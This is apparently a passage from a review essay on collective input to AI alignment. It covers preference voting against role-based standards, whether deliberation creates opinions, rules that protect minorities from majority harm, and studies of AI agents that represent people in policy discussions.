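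A fair procedure can also produce a terrible result. Gabriel points out that people in the past accepted serious injustices, and warns against tying AI too closely to the morality of the present. He therefore considers two other ways of finding principles. One is to look for principles, such as human rights, that people already support for different reasons. The other is John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing their own beliefs or their position in society.

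### Reasons, roles and rights

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences come from values and reasons, so a vote is only evidence of what matters. In their example, a developer asks users whether they would personally enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, and most say yes. If the developer asked instead whether a chatbot *should* write such stories, users would be voting on an overall judgement, which would include the interests of the original writers.

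They also argue that in ordinary preference training, a contractor who decides which of two answers is more helpful is applying a standard rather than expressing a personal wish, much as a dog show judge can pick the best poodle without wanting one. On this view, developers already train chatbots to meet the standards of a role, even if they describe it as satisfying human preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose chatbot should act as a good assistant. Such an assistant allows for the possibility that it doesn't know what a person wants, and doesn't claim to know the best option when a choice is hard. It respects the person's values but may refuse to help them harm others. It would help a parent think through whether to buy a twelve-year-old a smartphone, and the fact that 60% of other parents prefer one answer would hardly matter.

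Standards for a role may also last longer than votes on particular answers. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that preference data are a snapshot, while users and the world keep changing. An assistant that respects a user's values can adjust when those values change.

However, people disagree about what a good assistant should do, as they did in OpenAI's trial. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that society has to settle the standards collectively, and they consider Collective Constitutional AI a step towards this. Their argument is therefore more about what to vote on and how to use the result than about replacing voting. They distinguish the rule for combining votes from the standard that makes an outcome right. A developer can use max-min agreement because it tends to protect minorities, without believing that the highest-scoring answer is always just.

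### Do votes report opinions or create them?

Suppose a parent who has never thought much about phones in schools votes for an all-day ban. She then reads a statement by a father whose son has diabetes and uses his phone to monitor his blood sugar. If she voted again, she would want an exception. Her second vote would express an opinion she formed through the consultation, not one she held before it.

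Konya and colleagues don't see this as a problem. They expect deliberation to change people's preferences as they learn more, and they define a person's will by their final judgement, so the second vote measures it better. They also consider giving weight to people's past and expected future wills, but leave open how much. Revel and Pénigaud see helping people form a considered opinion as much of the purpose of deliberation.

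Both views face a problem that Revel and Pénigaud describe in deliberative polls, where a representative sample learns about a subject, discusses it and then votes. The result estimates what the public would think if everyone had done the same. Most people haven't, so it isn't their opinion. An organiser can collect quick votes that resemble the population's current views, or considered votes from people whose views may no longer be typical.

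*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how far people's views move. In the study, 746 Americans divided a budget among four priorities for AI safety before and after several procedures. Their own allocations changed by 15.4 percentage points on average when they took part in a discussion with AI agents, and by 13.9 points when an agent spoke for them. But the study had no group that answered twice without a procedure in between, and people who split a budget on an unfamiliar subject would probably give somewhat different figures the second time anyway. The 1.5-point difference between the two procedures is statistically significant, so taking part seems to have changed people's views slightly more than being represented did.

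A voting platform could run a similar test by asking everyone to vote on a few statements at the beginning and again at the end, but showing other people's statements to only half the voters, with the rest as a control group. Publishing both sets of votes would show how much of the agreement existed beforehand. The cause of a change matters as well as its size. The parent changed her mind after learning something relevant from the diabetic boy's father. If she had changed it because the platform showed her mostly one side, the organisers would be more responsible for her new opinion.

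AI systems may also influence the opinions that developers later collect. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) discusses research that treats alignment as a process in which people and AI systems change each other. Many people who vote on how chatbots should behave already use chatbots shaped by earlier raters. They may approve of the usual style of answer partly because they are used to it.

### When a popular rule harms a few people

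The diabetic boy's case is also hard for the voting rules. Suppose 1,000 parents vote on an all-day phone ban, 700 in opinion group A and 300 in group B. Ten of them, seven in A and three in B, have a child who needs a phone for medical reasons, and all ten vote against the ban. In both groups, 90% of the other parents vote for it. The ban gets 89.1% approval both overall and in each group.

Average approval and both bridging rules therefore give the ban a very high score. Bridging protects groups that vote differently from each other, but these ten parents are spread across both groups and lower each group's approval by less than a point. The proportional veto wouldn't reliably help either, because it gives a coalition of 1% very little power. The parents object because of what could happen to their children, but all these rules depend on how many people object.

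*Justice After Identity* (2026) warns that an AI system can reflect the majority's values while placing serious burdens on minorities. It calls for a procedure that separates legitimate pluralism from preventable harm. If a ban takes away a child's medical device, that is a preventable harm, but a parent who just dislikes the ban has an opinion that others may outvote. Other cases are less clear, such as when members of a religious minority object to a chatbot's jokes about their beliefs.

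Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest several ways to protect people with a special claim. A developer could give copyright holders a veto over the copying of their work. For judgements about harm, it could choose raters from the people most affected, who have more at stake and often know more about the harm. If raters disagree sharply, it could follow whoever objects most strongly. These methods could prevent a model from learning to ignore discrimination that most raters fail to notice. But somebody has to decide who is affected, and following the strongest objection gives people a reason to exaggerate.

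Rights could limit what a vote may decide. Parents behind the veil of ignorance, who might turn out to have a diabetic child, would surely insist on a medical exception, since it would hardly burden the others. According to Gabriel, human rights not to be harmed have wide support but leave many questions open, while rights to goods and services give more guidance but have less support. Rights may therefore rule out the worst policies without settling how a chatbot should discuss vaccines.

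As another option, Conitzer and colleagues suggest that people with different values could have different AI systems, just as friends who can't agree on a restaurant can split up. This could work for religious advice or the style of a chatbot's answers. It doesn't help when everyone has to live under one rule, as in a school. Separate systems could also divide people unnecessarily, and systems with different goals might come into conflict.

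A majority will sometimes protect a minority if someone proposes it, as the participants in Collective Constitutional AI did for people with disabilities. A ban with a medical exception would probably be more popular than a ban without one. The greater danger is that nobody proposes the exception, or that it gets lost among thousands of statements. A majority may reasonably override what a minority merely prefers. But a claim of serious harm deserves investigation even if only one person makes it and 89% of raters approve of the proposal.

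### AI representatives instead of votes

If votes leave out people's reasons, an AI agent could instead argue for each person, and could join more discussions than anyone has time for. In Anthis and colleagues' system, an agent interviews a person and then joins a written discussion with other people's agents. Each agent sends one message per round, and another AI system redrafts the policy as the discussion goes on.

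In the first experiments, language models also played the people. The researchers ran 1,000 discussions about rules for swarms of AI agents, and every one ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. When the researchers then had the agents divide a fixed budget among four priorities, the agents disagreed. The early unanimity probably reflects how easily people and agents accept general wording more than it reflects shared preferences.

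The researchers used 5,947 of these budget discussions to find out what gives an agent influence, measured by how close the final budget was to the one its simulated person wanted. Agents had more influence when they were instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferred figures, and when they spoke later. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those based on four other models, and agents based on Mistral Large had the least. Whether an agent relied on logic or on stories and emotion made no significant difference. Giving everybody one agent therefore doesn't give everybody equal influence, and people who know how to instruct their agents would have an advantage.

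The 746 Americans tried three procedures in random order. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents. In another, an agent represented them in the discussion. In the third, a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. Their average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 when they took part themselves, 6.9 when an agent represented them and 6.1 with the single system. Anthis and colleagues report that using an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and taking part, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% figure comes from the most favourable of three measures of satisfaction. The table gives each procedure's lead over the single system in standard deviations.

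| Measure | Lead of the agent | Lead of taking part | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Direct comparison at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction during the procedure | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Fairness questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

Most participants preferred to take part themselves rather than be represented by an agent, even though the other members of the discussion were AI agents. They split evenly between being represented and having a discussion among humans. They generally thought their agents had represented them accurately, and differences in perceived accuracy explained almost none of the preference for taking part. People may simply value having their own say. One participant felt their agent had been "steamrolled", and 80% were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation. The ratings don't show whether the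 final budgets were any closer to what people wanted, and Anthis and colleagues say their simple task makes changes in the group's decisions hard to detect.

Speaking through an AI system may leave dissenters less satisfied. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) studied groups in which junior members disagreed with senior ones. The juniors' average satisfaction with the process was 3.79 without the AI's help, 2.92 when the AI passed on their objections anonymously, and 4.92 when it offered counterarguments instead.

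*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where agents can join discussions while their users are away, using a stored memory of earlier interviews. Opinions the agents wrote from memory were more alike than those written after an interview on the topic, with an average similarity of 0.745 against 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same four words. Only 33 opinions in the comparison came from topic interviews, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But an agent's opinion is in effect a predicted vote plus an argument, and language models also tend to understate the variety of people's views when they predict survey answers.

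Users of the platform can correct their agents at any time, but only 8 of 91 had ever revised an opinion. The others may have been satisfied, or may never have checked. A correction also doesn't show whether the agent was wrong or the user changed their mind. Low and colleagues also question whether a discussion can change the views of people who aren't there, and changing views is one of the main reasons to deliberate.

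Agents may be better at raising points than at settling them. An agent that knew about the diabetic boy could propose a medical exception in a consultation his father had never heard of, and the other parents could then vote on it themselves.
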